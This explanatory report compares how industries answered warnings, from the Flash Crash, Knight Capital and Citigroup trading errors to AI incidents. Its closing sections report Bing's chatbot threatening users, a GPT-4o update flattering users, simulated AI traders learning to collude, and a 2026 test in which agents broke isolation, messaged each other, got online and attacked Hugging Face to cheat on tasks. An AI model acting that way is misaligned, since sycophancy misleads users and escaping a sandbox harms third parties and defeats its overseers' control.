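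### The Flash Crash

On May 6, 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. That September the staffs of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, published a joint reconstruction. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, quote its sequence of events, given here in New York time:

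- 2:32 p.m.: A mutual fund company begins selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures that follow the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. The company's program sells at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.
- 2:32 to 2:45: High-frequency traders and others absorb the first sales, but prices then fall quickly. The program sells about 35,000 contracts.
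- 2:45:28: Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remain, under 1 percent of that morning's level. The futures exchange's computers pause trading for five seconds.
- 2:45:33: Trading resumes, and the E-mini price steadies and then recovers.
- 2:40 to 3:00: More than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds go through at prices at least 60 percent away from those at 2:40.
- 3:08: Most prices are close to normal again.

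The company was reportedly Waddell & Reed (FOW, *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*). Its program sold the contracts in about 20 minutes, while a sale of that size would typically take several hours (The Economist, *What caused the flash crash*). According to the official account, the program's main weakness was that it tied its selling to trading volume. High-frequency traders were passing contracts back and forth among themselves, which raised the volume without adding real buyers, so the program sold faster.

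The worst prices came in individual shares. Many trading firms had their own safety limits, which stopped their programs when prices moved too far. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that this removed buyers from the market. Each firm's response was sensible on its own, but together they left some sell orders with only "stub quotes," placeholder bids as low as a cent that nobody expected to use. Shares in the consulting company Accenture briefly sold for one cent. Exchanges later canceled the most extreme trades.

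People still disagree about the cause. The fund company sold more than half of its contracts after 2:45, while prices were recovering, so the size of its order can't be the whole explanation. The data company Nanex argued that the program never sold aggressively, but researchers who had the trading records found that half of its orders were market orders, which accept whatever price is available.

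High-frequency traders apparently did not start the crash, though they were an obvious suspect. Kirilenko and colleagues examined every E-mini trade that day and on the three days before, and found that these traders behaved during the crash much as they usually did. They were also never likely to absorb the selling, because they and slower market makers together never held a net total of more than 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of the fund company's order.

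In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with manipulating E-mini prices on May 6, 2010, and many other days by placing large orders that he meant to cancel, a practice known as spoofing. He pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing in 2016. His orders may have made the market more fragile, but they are unlikely to have been the main cause of the crash, because he did the same thing on many days without one.

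### What the exchanges imposed

Benzinga's *SEC Report* notes that the market-wide halts never took effect during the Flash Crash. The Dow fell about 9 percent below its previous close, just short of the 10 percent threshold. Even a 10 percent fall would not have stopped the market, because the 1998 rules required a 20 percent fall after 2:30 p.m., and the fund company started selling two minutes later.

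The exchanges closed this gap in stages, with the SEC's approval. In June 2010, five weeks after the crash, they began pausing trading in a large company's shares for five minutes whenever the price moved 10 percent within five minutes. They banned stub quotes that December. But the pauses started only after someone had traded at a bad price. The first one, on June 16, stopped trading in the Washington Post Company after a few mistaken trades doubled its share price.

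Price bands, which took effect on April 8, 2013, prevent such trades. Shares in most large companies can't trade more than 5 percent above or below their average price over the previous five minutes, with wider limits at some times of day. If the price stays at a limit for 15 seconds, trading pauses. On the same day, the exchanges changed the triggers for market-wide trading halts to falls of 7, 13 and 20 percent in the S&P 500. The Flash Crash would have triggered a halt under these rules.

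The new controls faced their first severe test on August 24, 2015, when share prices plunged at the opening. Exchanges paused trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds. Many exchange-traded funds, which hold a collection of shares and normally trade close to the value of those shares, sold for far less. Pausing shares one by one had made the problem worse, because with so many paused, traders couldn't tell what the funds were worth. The exchanges later changed how they restart trading after a pause, and the SEC made the price bands permanent in 2019.

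The market-wide halts worked better in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread. They stopped trading four times in eight trading days, first on March 9, a few minutes after the market opened (Fortune, 2020). Each time, trading resumed after 15 minutes and the S&P 500 never reached the next threshold, though it closed 12 percent down on March 16. A group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had worked as intended. But the group was judging its own members' system, and the Federal Reserve was also supporting the markets that month, so the halts were not solely responsible for the outcome.

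China fared much worse with thresholds that were closer together. In January 2016 it introduced rules that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5 percent fall and closed the market for the day after a 7 percent fall. Falling prices triggered both on the first day. On January 7 investors rushed to sell before the market could close, and it shut within half an hour of opening. The government suspended the system that night.

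Cryptocurrency markets have no common trading halt. Many crypto exchanges automatically sell a borrower's holdings when their value falls too low, which can push prices down further and trigger more sales. On October 10, 2025, after President Trump threatened new tariffs on China, exchanges closed about $19 billion of borrowers' positions this way within a day. Some smaller coins lost more than half their value before partly recovering, while the S&P 500 fell 2.7 percent on the same news. Crypto prices are more volatile anyway, so the lack of a common halt explains only part of the difference.

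### Knight Capital

Halts limit the damage after programs go wrong, while the SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010, is meant to prevent the errors. It requires brokers to have automatic controls that block mistaken orders and orders too large for the firm's finances. Firms had to comply with most of it by July 14, 2011. The SEC had proposed the rule in January 2010, four months before the Flash Crash. The crash may have helped it pass, and people often describe the rule as a response to the crash.

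Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, was subject to this rule when it lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes on August 1, 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg sent small orders to exchanges until they had filled a customer's larger order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that told Power Peg when to stop, and didn't retest the function afterward.

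In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for the same system and reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to seven servers and missed the eighth. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

When the market opened on August 1, orders with that setting activated Power Peg on the eighth server. Power Peg had no working counter, so it kept sending orders long after it had filled the customers' requests. Knight made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders and ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions. While staff tried to find the fault, the system kept trading, and they removed the new code from the other seven servers, which activated Power Peg there too.

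Knight had a warning that morning. Between 8:01 and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent a group of employees 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled." Knight had not designed these messages as alarms, and employees generally didn't read them.

Knight Capital had an earlier warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to set real prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight restricted that system's hours, made it stop after a trade, and added an item to a checklist. According to the SEC, Knight limited itself to preventing "the exact problem at hand" and did not consider whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

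Before the market access rule took effect, Knight's staff listed the company's existing controls, confirmed that they worked, and concluded that it complied. The rule should have made them ask what would happen if the system that sent orders to exchanges malfunctioned, but they never did. One account that collected the unwanted shares had a limit of $2 million, but exceeding it did not stop any trading. The chief executive's annual certificate said only that Knight had "processes" for complying.

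Knight paid $12 million in the first case the SEC brought under the rule (SEC, 2013) and agreed to have an independent consultant review its software and controls. The trading loss did Knight far more damage than the penalty. Investors had to rescue the firm within days, and it merged with a rival in 2013.

### Did other firms learn from Knight?

Runaway programs were already common before Knight's loss. Carol Clark of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago reported in October 2012 that two-thirds of the proprietary trading firms and all of the exchanges in an interview study had experienced at least one. Most presumably did little harm, which would have made them easy to treat as normal.

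A year after Knight's loss, a software error at Goldman Sachs sent about 16,000 mispriced options orders to exchanges before the market opened. The exchanges canceled or repriced many of the trades, which kept Goldman's loss to $38 million. In 2016 the SEC fined Merrill Lynch for setting limits too high to be useful. One limit allowed orders of 5 million shares in a stock that normally traded about 79,000 shares a day. Both firms had controls, as the rule required, but they did not stop the errors.

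The CFTC tried to go further in futures, where the Flash Crash had begun. In November 2015 it proposed requiring firms to test their algorithms, limit them, and keep their source code available for inspection. Trading firms objected strongly to the last requirement because their code is a valuable trade secret. The CFTC narrowed the proposal in 2016 and withdrew it in June 2020. That December it adopted general principles that make futures exchanges responsible for preventing disruptions. The futures market therefore still relies mainly on exchanges and brokers to catch a trading firm's mistakes.

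### Citigroup and the 711 warnings

On May 2, 2022, a Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. The trader typed 58 million into the quantity box instead of the value box, which created an order for $444 billion. The screen should have shown the mistake, but a data feed was down. The software therefore multiplied the quantity by a default price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which was the number the trader expected except for the minus sign.

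A pop-up window then listed 711 warnings, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's financial markets regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Only the first 18 were visible without scrolling, and with one click the trader dismissed every warning that could be dismissed. A second window showed the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK."

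Other controls did stop most of the order:

| Stage | Value of orders |
|---|---|
| Order the trader meant to place | $58 million |
| Order the trader created | $444 billion |
| Left after blocks that traders could not override | $196 billion |
| Accepted by the trading algorithm | $189 billion |
| Left after the algorithm suspended some orders | $24.6 billion |
| Sold before the trader canceled | $1.4 billion |

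The controls and the trader's cancellation stopped more than 99 percent of the mistaken order, but Citigroup still sold 24 times as much as it had intended. An index of European shares fell about 4 percent within five minutes. The employees responsible for monitoring the algorithm received 284 alerts about large orders, but they were calling other desks and checking the news to find out why the market was falling. The trader noticed the mistake and canceled the order after about 14 minutes. Citigroup lost $48 million.

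A block on the total value of an order would have prevented all of this. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since May 2013, but the bank had never extended it to London. Another safeguard suspended trading in a share once its price had moved 5 percent. Citigroup had raised that limit to 15 percent in March 2020, because prices were so volatile at the start of the pandemic, and had not reviewed it since.

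Citigroup had several earlier warnings. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), from the Bank of England's banking supervisor, describes trading errors in 2018, 2020 and 2021. In the 2021 error, a program sent more than a million orders for one company's shares in under 20 minutes. An attempt to remove duplicate checks had accidentally disabled the control that should have stopped it. Citigroup's auditors reported in August 2020 that nobody monitored how often traders overrode warnings. After the 2020 error, the trader involved said that the same kind of pop-up often appeared because of data problems. Traders had good reason to expect that most warnings meant nothing, which made the warnings less likely to stop a real error.

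Citigroup responded to these warnings. It repaired the 2021 fault within two days, fixed most of the problems its auditors found, and drew up 59 improvements after regulators asked banks to assess their controls. But it did not add the most important block in London until May 13, 2022, 11 days after the error and nine years after it was in place in New York. The two regulators fined Citigroup a total of £61.6 million in 2024.

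| Warning | Main change | Who made it | Kind of response | Response lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash of October 1987 | Market-wide halts | Exchanges | Course correction | 12 months |
| Hedge fund losses, August 2007 | None known | Nobody | No known change | Not applicable |
| Flash Crash, 2010 | Pauses in single shares | Exchanges | Process change, until price bands replaced it | 5 weeks |
| Flash Crash, 2010 | Market access rule, already proposed | SEC | Course correction | 14 months |
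| Flash Crash, 2010 | Price bands | Exchanges | Course correction | 35 months |
| Knight's test-data loss, 2011 | Changes to one trading system | Knight | Specific fix | Under 10 months |
| Knight's $460 million loss, 2012 | Outside review of software and controls | Knight, in a settlement with the SEC | Process change | More than 14 months |
| Citigroup's error, 2022 | Block on very large orders | Citigroup | Specific fix | 11 days |

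Exchanges probably had an easier task than trading firms. A few exchanges could protect the whole market by agreeing on one rule, and a trading halt works even if nobody knows why prices are falling. A firm has to anticipate its own mistakes, and controls that slow its orders can lose it business. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to firms, because regulators' reports rarely mention controls that prevented a loss.

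### Programs that learn to trade

Regulators now worry about trading programs that use AI to work out their own strategies. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the British financial system, warned that firms relying on similar AI models might all sell at once. Firms using similar trading programs did this in 1987 and 2007. The committee also raised the less familiar possibility that a model could learn that market turmoil is profitable and act to make it more likely, even though nobody had instructed it to.

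Some experimental evidence suggests that programs can learn harmful strategies unprompted. Winston Wei Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated markets in which AI traders learned by trial and error. The traders learned to avoid competing with one another, which raised their profits, without communicating or being told to cooperate. Real markets have many more participants and change constantly, so such behavior may be harder to learn there.

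In August 2025 the FCA published a review of trading firms' controls on their algorithms. It found improvements since its 2018 review, but some firms still had weaknesses in testing and record-keeping. Those weaknesses matter more for a program that keeps learning, because its behavior can change after it is tested. Price bands and limits on a firm's total orders depend much less than testing does on predicting what a program will do.

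## Why were some warnings acted on and others absorbed?

Stock exchanges introduced trading halts a year after the 1987 crash, but Tesla took more than seven years to recall Autopilot. The table compares these two warnings with 15 others. "Argument" marks cases where scientists were mainly worried about experiments nobody had done yet.

| Warning | Kind | Main response | Voluntary or forced? | Response lag | Did it last? |
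|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter on recombinant DNA, 1974 | Argument | Restraint, then process change | Voluntary, then a condition of funding | None for the pause; 23 months for the rules | Rules: yes |
| Damaged O-rings, from 1981 | Near misses | No effective change before the Challenger disaster | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Stock market crash, 1987 | Harmful event | Process change | Exchanges acted, under official pressure | 12 months | Yes |
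| Morris worm, 1988 | Harmful event | Process change (CERT) | A government agency acted | 2 to 5 weeks | Yes |
| Jesse Gelsinger's death, 1999 | Harmful event | Process change | Forced | 6 months | Yes |
| Mousepox experiment, 2001 | Alarming result | No change | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Code Red and Nimda, 2001 | Harmful events | Restraint, then process change | Voluntary, under pressure from customers | 7 months; about 3 years | Process change: yes |
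| Hedge fund losses, 2007 | Harmful event | None known | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Bird flu experiments, 2011 | Alarming result | Restraint, then process change | Voluntary, then a condition of funding | 1 month; 14 months | Review: yes |
| Knight's test-data loss, 2011 | Harmful event | Specific fix | Voluntary | Under 10 months | Too narrow to prevent the 2012 loss |
| CDC anthrax accident, 2014 | Near miss | Process change | Forced | Almost 3 years | Yes |
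| Autopilot crashes, from 2016 | Harmful events | Specific fix | Forced | 7 years and 7 months | In place, but perhaps inadequate |
| Uber's fatal crash, 2018 | Harmful event | Restraint, then process change | Mostly voluntary | 1 day; 9 months | About 2 years |
| Citigroup's trading errors, 2018–2021 | Harmful events | Specific fixes | Mixed | 2 days for the 2021 fault | Too narrow to prevent the 2022 error |
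| Cruise dragging, 2023 | Harmful event | Restraint | Forced | 22 days | Until GM closed the business |
| First signs of a PHP flaw, 2024 | Alarming result | Specific fix | Voluntary | About 2 years | Too early to judge |
| Mirror life, 2024 | Argument | Restraint | Voluntary | A few months | Too early to judge |

Seven of the 17 warnings led to a course correction. In six of them, a funder, a regulator, another government agency or the exchanges made the lasting change, rather than the laboratory or company whose work had caused the alarm. The exception is Microsoft, which overhauled its own development process after Code Red and Nimda.

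The amount of harm doesn't explain the differences. Several people had died in Autopilot crashes before the recall, while California suspended Cruise's permits 22 days after a crash that injured one person.

### Problems, solutions and politics

The best-known theory of why governments act on some problems and neglect others comes from the political scientist John Kingdon. In 1984 he described three streams that usually run separately: problems competing for attention, proposals that experts are working on, and politics, including elections and the public mood. Policy can change when the three meet, usually briefly, in what he called a policy window. An accident can open a window, but someone needs to have a proposal ready and push for it.

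*From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026) cites research by Thomas Birkland showing that dramatic events don't automatically create opportunities for policy change. Much depends on how clear the causes are and whether organized groups are ready to use the event.

Kingdon's account fits some of the cases well. The SEC had proposed its rule on brokers' controls before the Flash Crash, and adopted it six months afterwards. PHP's maintainers could think only of fixes with serious drawbacks, and they left a dangerous flaw open for about two years. A proposal can also reach the agenda without being adopted. The CFTC formally proposed stricter controls on trading algorithms in 2015, but the firms objected and it eventually withdrew the plan.

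But Tesla and Citigroup both had solutions available. Citigroup's New York desk had been using the missing block for nine years. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) calls Tesla an "industry outlier" because it combined weak driver monitoring with a system drivers could use almost anywhere. Other carmakers were already selling more cautious designs.

Kingdon's defenders could blame unfavorable politics for any failure, including those cases, unless somebody measures the politics before the outcome is known. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, acknowledges that critics have faulted studies using Kingdon's framework for not defining or measuring the main concepts consistently. It found 3,459 articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited the framework, but only 334 whose abstracts said they applied or tested it. Researchers have since proposed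 more specific predictions, such as that a proposal is more likely to succeed if it is affordable and faces little organized opposition.

Kingdon was also explaining governments. A company's managers can change a product without waiting for an election, so his theory applies more to the regulators in the table than to the developers.

### Treaties, surprise and backlash

Writers on AI policy have studied which past disasters led to international agreements. Besides a ready solution and favorable politics, they emphasize existing institutions, a clear cause, and harm that crosses borders. All three were present after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. Radioactive fallout spread across Europe, its source was clear, and the International Atomic Energy Agency already had the experts and lawyers to draft treaties. Governments agreed on two within five months. The Fukushima accident of 2011 received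 the same top severity rating but led only to a nonbinding plan. Most of the harm was in Japan, but the Chernobyl treaties had also left less for new ones to do.

Whether the harm crossed borders explains little in the table, because almost all the responses were domestic. Having a clear cause seems to matter more, since Gelsinger's death had one and the hedge funds' losses in 2007 did not. Still, Knight knew exactly what had caused its 2011 loss and fixed only that specific problem.

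Other proposed conditions are that a warning be sudden and surprising, and that it turn people against the technology. The O-ring damage and Citigroup's errors built up gradually, and both organizations got used to them. But the 2007 losses apparently changed nothing, even though they were sudden and surprising, and concerns about mirror life led to restraint after years of discussion, without any event.

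A warning's effect seems to depend on whether it makes people hostile to a technology or more interested in it. After the mousepox paper, another group made an even deadlier version of the virus to test defenses. People who fear an attack may want more research of the kind that alarmed them.

### Who pays, and who can stop the work?

Developers have more reason to change if their failures lose them money. Microsoft overhauled its software after customers began to look for alternatives, and pension funds dropped portfolio insurance after it lost them money. The harm from Autopilot crashes fell mainly on drivers and other road users, at least until juries began to make Tesla pay. The ozone treaty of 1987 also fits this explanation. Chemists had warned in 1974 that certain industrial chemicals could destroy ozone, but manufacturers resisted regulation for a decade. The largest, DuPont, came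 to support regulation once it expected to profit from substitutes.

Near misses do the developer almost no harm, so this explanation implies that the incentive to change is weakest when a change could still prevent a disaster.

An outside body that can stop the work provides an incentive earlier. For years Tesla resisted the NTSB's recommendations, which had no legal force. NHTSA, which can order a recall, began presenting its concerns to Tesla on October 16, 2023, according to its *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), and Tesla filed the recall 57 days later.

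California put similar pressure on Tesla over the name "Autopilot." In December 2025, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) ruled that the name misled buyers and gave Tesla 60 days to act or have its dealer license suspended for 30 days. Tesla had stopped using the name in its California marketing by February 17, 2026, according to the DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026).

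These responses look quick partly because the regulators had already spent years on their cases. NHTSA's investigation had been open for more than two years, and California had filed its accusations in November 2023. Pressure also doesn't guarantee a good remedy. In *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), NHTSA asked why Tesla's recall had left out other updates that seemed to address the same concerns.

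### Three paired comparisons

Comparing similar cases removes some of the differences between industries, though never all of them.

Uber and Tesla each had a fatal crash in which the person who was supposed to supervise the car was not paying attention. Uber stopped testing the next day, but Tesla kept selling Autopilot. This comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of being able to shift responsibility to someone else. Uber owned the car and employed the operator, while Tesla could say that its customer had agreed to watch the road.

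Uber's changes were substantial. According to the NTSB, when Uber simulated the crash with its new software, the simulated car began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided hitting Elaine Herzberg. Removing the one-second delay before hard braking did not increase false alarms, although by then Uber was testing at no more than 25 mph.

But Uber also had much less to lose by stopping, because it had no self-driving product on sale. The public reaction was probably also affected by who was hit: Herzberg was a bystander, whereas the victim of Tesla's 2016 crash was the driver. The rest of the industry may not have learned from Uber's crash. In draft testimony to the Senate, NTSB (2019) was still concerned about the safety culture of the many other companies testing self-driving cars.

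Knight and Citigroup both made small trading errors, fixed only the immediate problems, and then made a much larger error. Comparing them tests whether the cost of failure matters, because the large error hurt Knight far more. Knight's loss was about four times its 2011 profit and brought it close to bankruptcy (Los Angeles Times, *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine*, 2013). Citigroup lost $48 million, little more than one day's profit.

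Knight had far more to lose but was no better prepared. Its earlier loss had been only $7.5 million, so it didn't foresee a much larger one.

Citigroup also had the benefit of a supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority, that noticed the problem and criticized the bank's controls in 2019, 2020 and 2021. Citigroup's auditors tested controls on the desk that later made the error and rated 79 percent of them effective in June 2018, but only 61 percent in November 2020. They tested more controls the second time, so the lower figure may not reflect a real decline, but it doesn't show improvement. Equity derivatives traders also changed the limits in one system about 985 times in just over a year without the required approval.

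The regulator did not fine Citigroup until 2024, in its first case under its rules on algorithmic trading, according to the barristers' chambers 11KBW (2024). The SEC's case against Knight was also its first under its market access rule. When each firm made its large error, it had not yet seen anyone punished under the rule it broke. The cases differ in other ways. Knight's error began with faulty software and Citigroup's with a typing mistake, and they happened in different countries a decade apart.

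In 1974 and again in 2012, prominent biologists voluntarily stopped some of their work, and a funder's rules later replaced each pause. The pauses differed mainly in timing. The 1974 pause came before most of the worrying experiments, so it postponed the danger. The flu researchers who paused in 2012 had already made the worrying viruses, so their pause only delayed further work.

The rules came 13 months after the pause began in the 2012 case, compared with 23 months in the 1970s. NIH had to invent a system for reviewing risky experiments in the 1970s, while in 2012 the government already had biosafety rules and an expert advisory board. This supports the idea that existing institutions speed up a response. But officials also had less to decide in the later case, because the 2013 framework at first covered a single virus, while the 1976 Guidelines covered a whole technique.

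### The warnings missing from the table

People remember warnings mainly because a disaster or a reform followed, which can distort comparisons between the warnings developers acted on and those they ignored. Suppose developers in an industry receive 200 warnings, act on 30 and ignore 170, and 10 of the ignored warnings are followed by disasters. If historians write about all 30 reforms and all 10 disasters, but only 10 of the other 160 warnings, developers will appear to have acted on 60% of warnings when they acted on 15%.

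| | All warnings | Remembered warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Developers acted | 30 of 200 (15%) | 30 of 50 (60%) |
| Ignored warnings that led to disaster | 10 of 170 (6%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |

Someone who studied only the remembered warnings would think developers respond four times as often as they do, and that ignoring a warning is about eight times as dangerous as it is.

Hindsight also makes old warnings look clearer than they were. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of obscure historical events and told some of them how the events had ended. They rated that ending as more likely than people who hadn't been told it did, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. Similarly, the 2016 Autopilot crash looks like an obvious warning to anyone who knows about the later ones, but NHTSA investigated it at the time and found no defect. Documents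 written before a disaster, such as Leon Ray's memos about the O-rings and Robbie Miller's email at Uber, avoid this problem, but people went looking for them because of the disasters.

The sample is also small for the number of explanations. There are 11: Kingdon's three conditions, the three emphasized for treaties, suddenness, surprise, backlash, who pays, and who can stop the work. If each is either present or absent, there are 2,048 possible combinations, and 17 cases can cover at most 17 of them. At least 12 of the cases are mainly American. The United States has powerful investigators and frequent lawsuits, both of which produce public records, and developers elsewhere may behave differently.

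Ignoring some of the warnings has so far caused no known harm. Nobody is known to have used the mousepox method to make a weapon in the 25 years since the paper appeared. When a developer ignores a warning and no harm follows, one outcome isn't enough to tell whether the developer was lucky or judged the risk correctly.

### Did the United States overreact to Three Mile Island?

A warning can also produce too strong a response. The most disputed example is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on March 28, 1979, when equipment failures and operators' mistakes caused part of a reactor core to melt. About 140,000 people left the area, but very little radiation escaped. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a similar accident and a cover-up, had opened 12 days earlier.

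Regulators tightened the rules on operator training and emergency planning, which made reactors safer and more expensive. Utilities canceled many planned reactors in the following years, and regulators did not approve construction of a new reactor until 2012.

Those who think the country overreacted point out that coal often supplied the electricity instead. Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated in 2007 that coal power in Europe killed about 25 people for every terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly through air pollution, compared with fewer than 0.1 for nuclear power. A 1,000-megawatt reactor running 60 percent of the time, which was typical in the early 1980s, would produce 5.3 terawatt-hours a year. If coal replaced it, the extra deaths would be roughly:

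5.3 × 25 = 130 a year

This is only a rough guide, because American coal plants and the people living near them differ from those in Europe. It also doesn't show how many of these deaths were due to the accident. Utilities had begun canceling reactors before 1979 because construction costs were rising and electricity demand was growing more slowly than expected. The accident probably made the decline worse, but the industry would have been in trouble anyway.

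The evidence of overreaction is stronger for Fukushima, after which Japan shut down all its reactors. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi found that the resulting rise in electricity prices led people to use less heating, and that this caused more deaths in cold weather than the accident itself did. European resistance to genetically modified crops may be another example. AI Impacts links that resistance to Dolly the sheep and mad cow disease, and rates both as having little relevance to the crops.

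Three Mile Island also led to one of the best examples of developers correcting themselves. In December 1979, nine months after the accident, American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and compares their performance. The companies fund it, and it still operates. After Chernobyl, it became the model for a worldwide association.

The companies had an unusual reason to cooperate, because another accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. The political scientist Joseph Rees called them "hostages of each other." Like Microsoft in 2002, they changed voluntarily when their business depended on winning back trust.

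### Which patterns survive?

The best-supported pattern is that developers act faster when an outside body can stop their work and is prepared to do so. The evidence includes a change within one company as well as comparisons between famous cases. Tesla resisted for years, then changed course within weeks of coming under serious pressure. Citigroup's experience suggests that criticism without a credible penalty is much less effective.

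The comparison of Uber and Tesla suggests that clear responsibility also speeds up a response. This effect is harder to separate from hindsight, because investigators often settle who was responsible long after a company has decided how to respond.

The claim that most lasting changes come from outside the developer is less certain. Agencies publish their rules, while companies rarely publicize changes to their internal procedures, so the table could be missing many voluntary corrections.

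The table gives weaker support to the idea that developers absorb gradual or ambiguous warnings than to the other patterns, because people forget gradual problems that never became disasters. But Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley found the same pattern in their study of US airlines, and they largely avoided this bias by also counting incidents that led to nothing.

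## What have AI developers changed after their own incidents?

In older technologies, developers usually acted fastest when an outside body could stop their work. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models twice in the second half of 2026, apparently without an order from any regulator. Companies had given up far less in earlier responses to AI failures, mostly withdrawing a product or limiting what people could do with it.

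### Tay and Bing

On March 23, 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that posted on Twitter and learned from the people who talked to it. Users got it to post racist messages, and Microsoft took it down within a day. Peter Lee, a Microsoft research executive, apologized and said the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this one. Microsoft had built Tay after the success of Xiaoice, a similar chatbot with about 40 million users in China, but that success was poor evidence of how people on Twitter would behave.

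Microsoft released a chatbot in its Bing search engine on February 7, 2023. In long conversations it threatened some users, and it told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, to leave his wife. During a limited test the previous November, at least one person in India had complained on a Microsoft support forum that the chatbot's replies were hostile. Ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited each conversation to five questions. It began relaxing the limit within a week.

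Microsoft responded with restraint when it withdrew Tay and with a specific fix when it limited Bing. Neither failure did much harm, but both were too public for Microsoft to ignore.

### The update that flattered people

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version praised bad ideas, encouraged people's anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this tendency to tell people what they want to hear "sycophancy". OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

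In a post on May 2, OpenAI said that some expert testers had told it before the release that the model's behavior felt slightly off. But the model scored well on standard tests, and a small user trial suggested that people liked it. OpenAI's staff had discussed sycophancy for some time but had not included it in pre-release tests. The company went ahead with the release, which it later called the wrong decision.

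One probable cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to reward agreeable answers, so the model became more agreeable. The user trial had the same weakness, since it also measured what people liked.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release, to give testers' impressions more weight, and to let some users try new versions early. It also said concerns about a model's behavior could block a launch even if the metrics looked good.

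Sycophancy became less common but did not disappear. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o that August, sycophantic replies in OpenAI's early measurements were 69 percent less common among free users and 75 percent less common among paying users than with the latest GPT-4o. Most of the improvement seems to have come with the new model, more than three months after the withdrawal. Many customers missed GPT-4o, and OpenAI restored it for paying users within days, keeping it in ChatGPT until February 2026. In November 2025, plaintiffs in seven lawsuits accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o too hastily and blamed the model for suicides and delusions.

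Other companies' models were sycophantic too. Myra Cheng and colleagues at Stanford reported in October 2025 that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did. Participants in their experiments rated the flattering answers more highly. Microsoft overhauled its software in 2002 partly because customers demanded better security, but customers' preference for flattery pushes AI developers toward sycophancy.

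OpenAI withdrew the update, which was a specific fix. It also changed its process by adding new tests, which probably count as a modest course correction because the company was still measuring sycophancy months later.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit flaws in software. It ran them as agents, which carry out long tasks without supervision. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to exchange messages, get online and break into other organizations' systems, including Hugging Face's. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face.

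The agents were mainly trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that those tasks made up 93 percent of the ones the agents discussed. The agents rarely gave up, even when a task looked impossible. OpenAI had also run the test without many of the safeguards it uses for customers. In later experiments, adding ChatGPT's normal instructions and software reduced the models' likelihood of attacking computer systems by a factor of up to 100 or more.

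OpenAI gives this sequence of events:

- Late May: One of its teams sees an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission.
- July 5: After agents overload an internal service, security staff open an investigation and start repairs.
- July 8: OpenAI finishes rebuilding the service, and agents get back online the same day.
- July 11 to 13: Agents break into Hugging Face's systems.
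- July 16: Hugging Face announces that it has had an intrusion.
- July 19 to 20: A security alert leads OpenAI to the agents, and then to their role at Hugging Face.
- July 21: OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible.

The July repair was a specific fix and failed within a day. The people who made it did not know what the other team had seen in May, so they treated a problem with the models' behavior as a problem with one service. As at NASA before the Challenger disaster, people inside the organization had the information, but it did not reach those who needed it in a form that alarmed them. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, it should have responded faster to some of the early signs.

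OpenAI announced its role within two days of the alert. Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion, so silence would have been risky. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, security researcher Marcus Hutchins said the announcement was public relations first and an admission of fault second. That week, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that others in the industry wanted more details. OpenAI promised a technical report and published it on August 26.

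### Who investigated, and within what limits

OpenAI investigated the incident itself, with help from the security company CrowdStrike. It also gave access to two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, who published separate findings.

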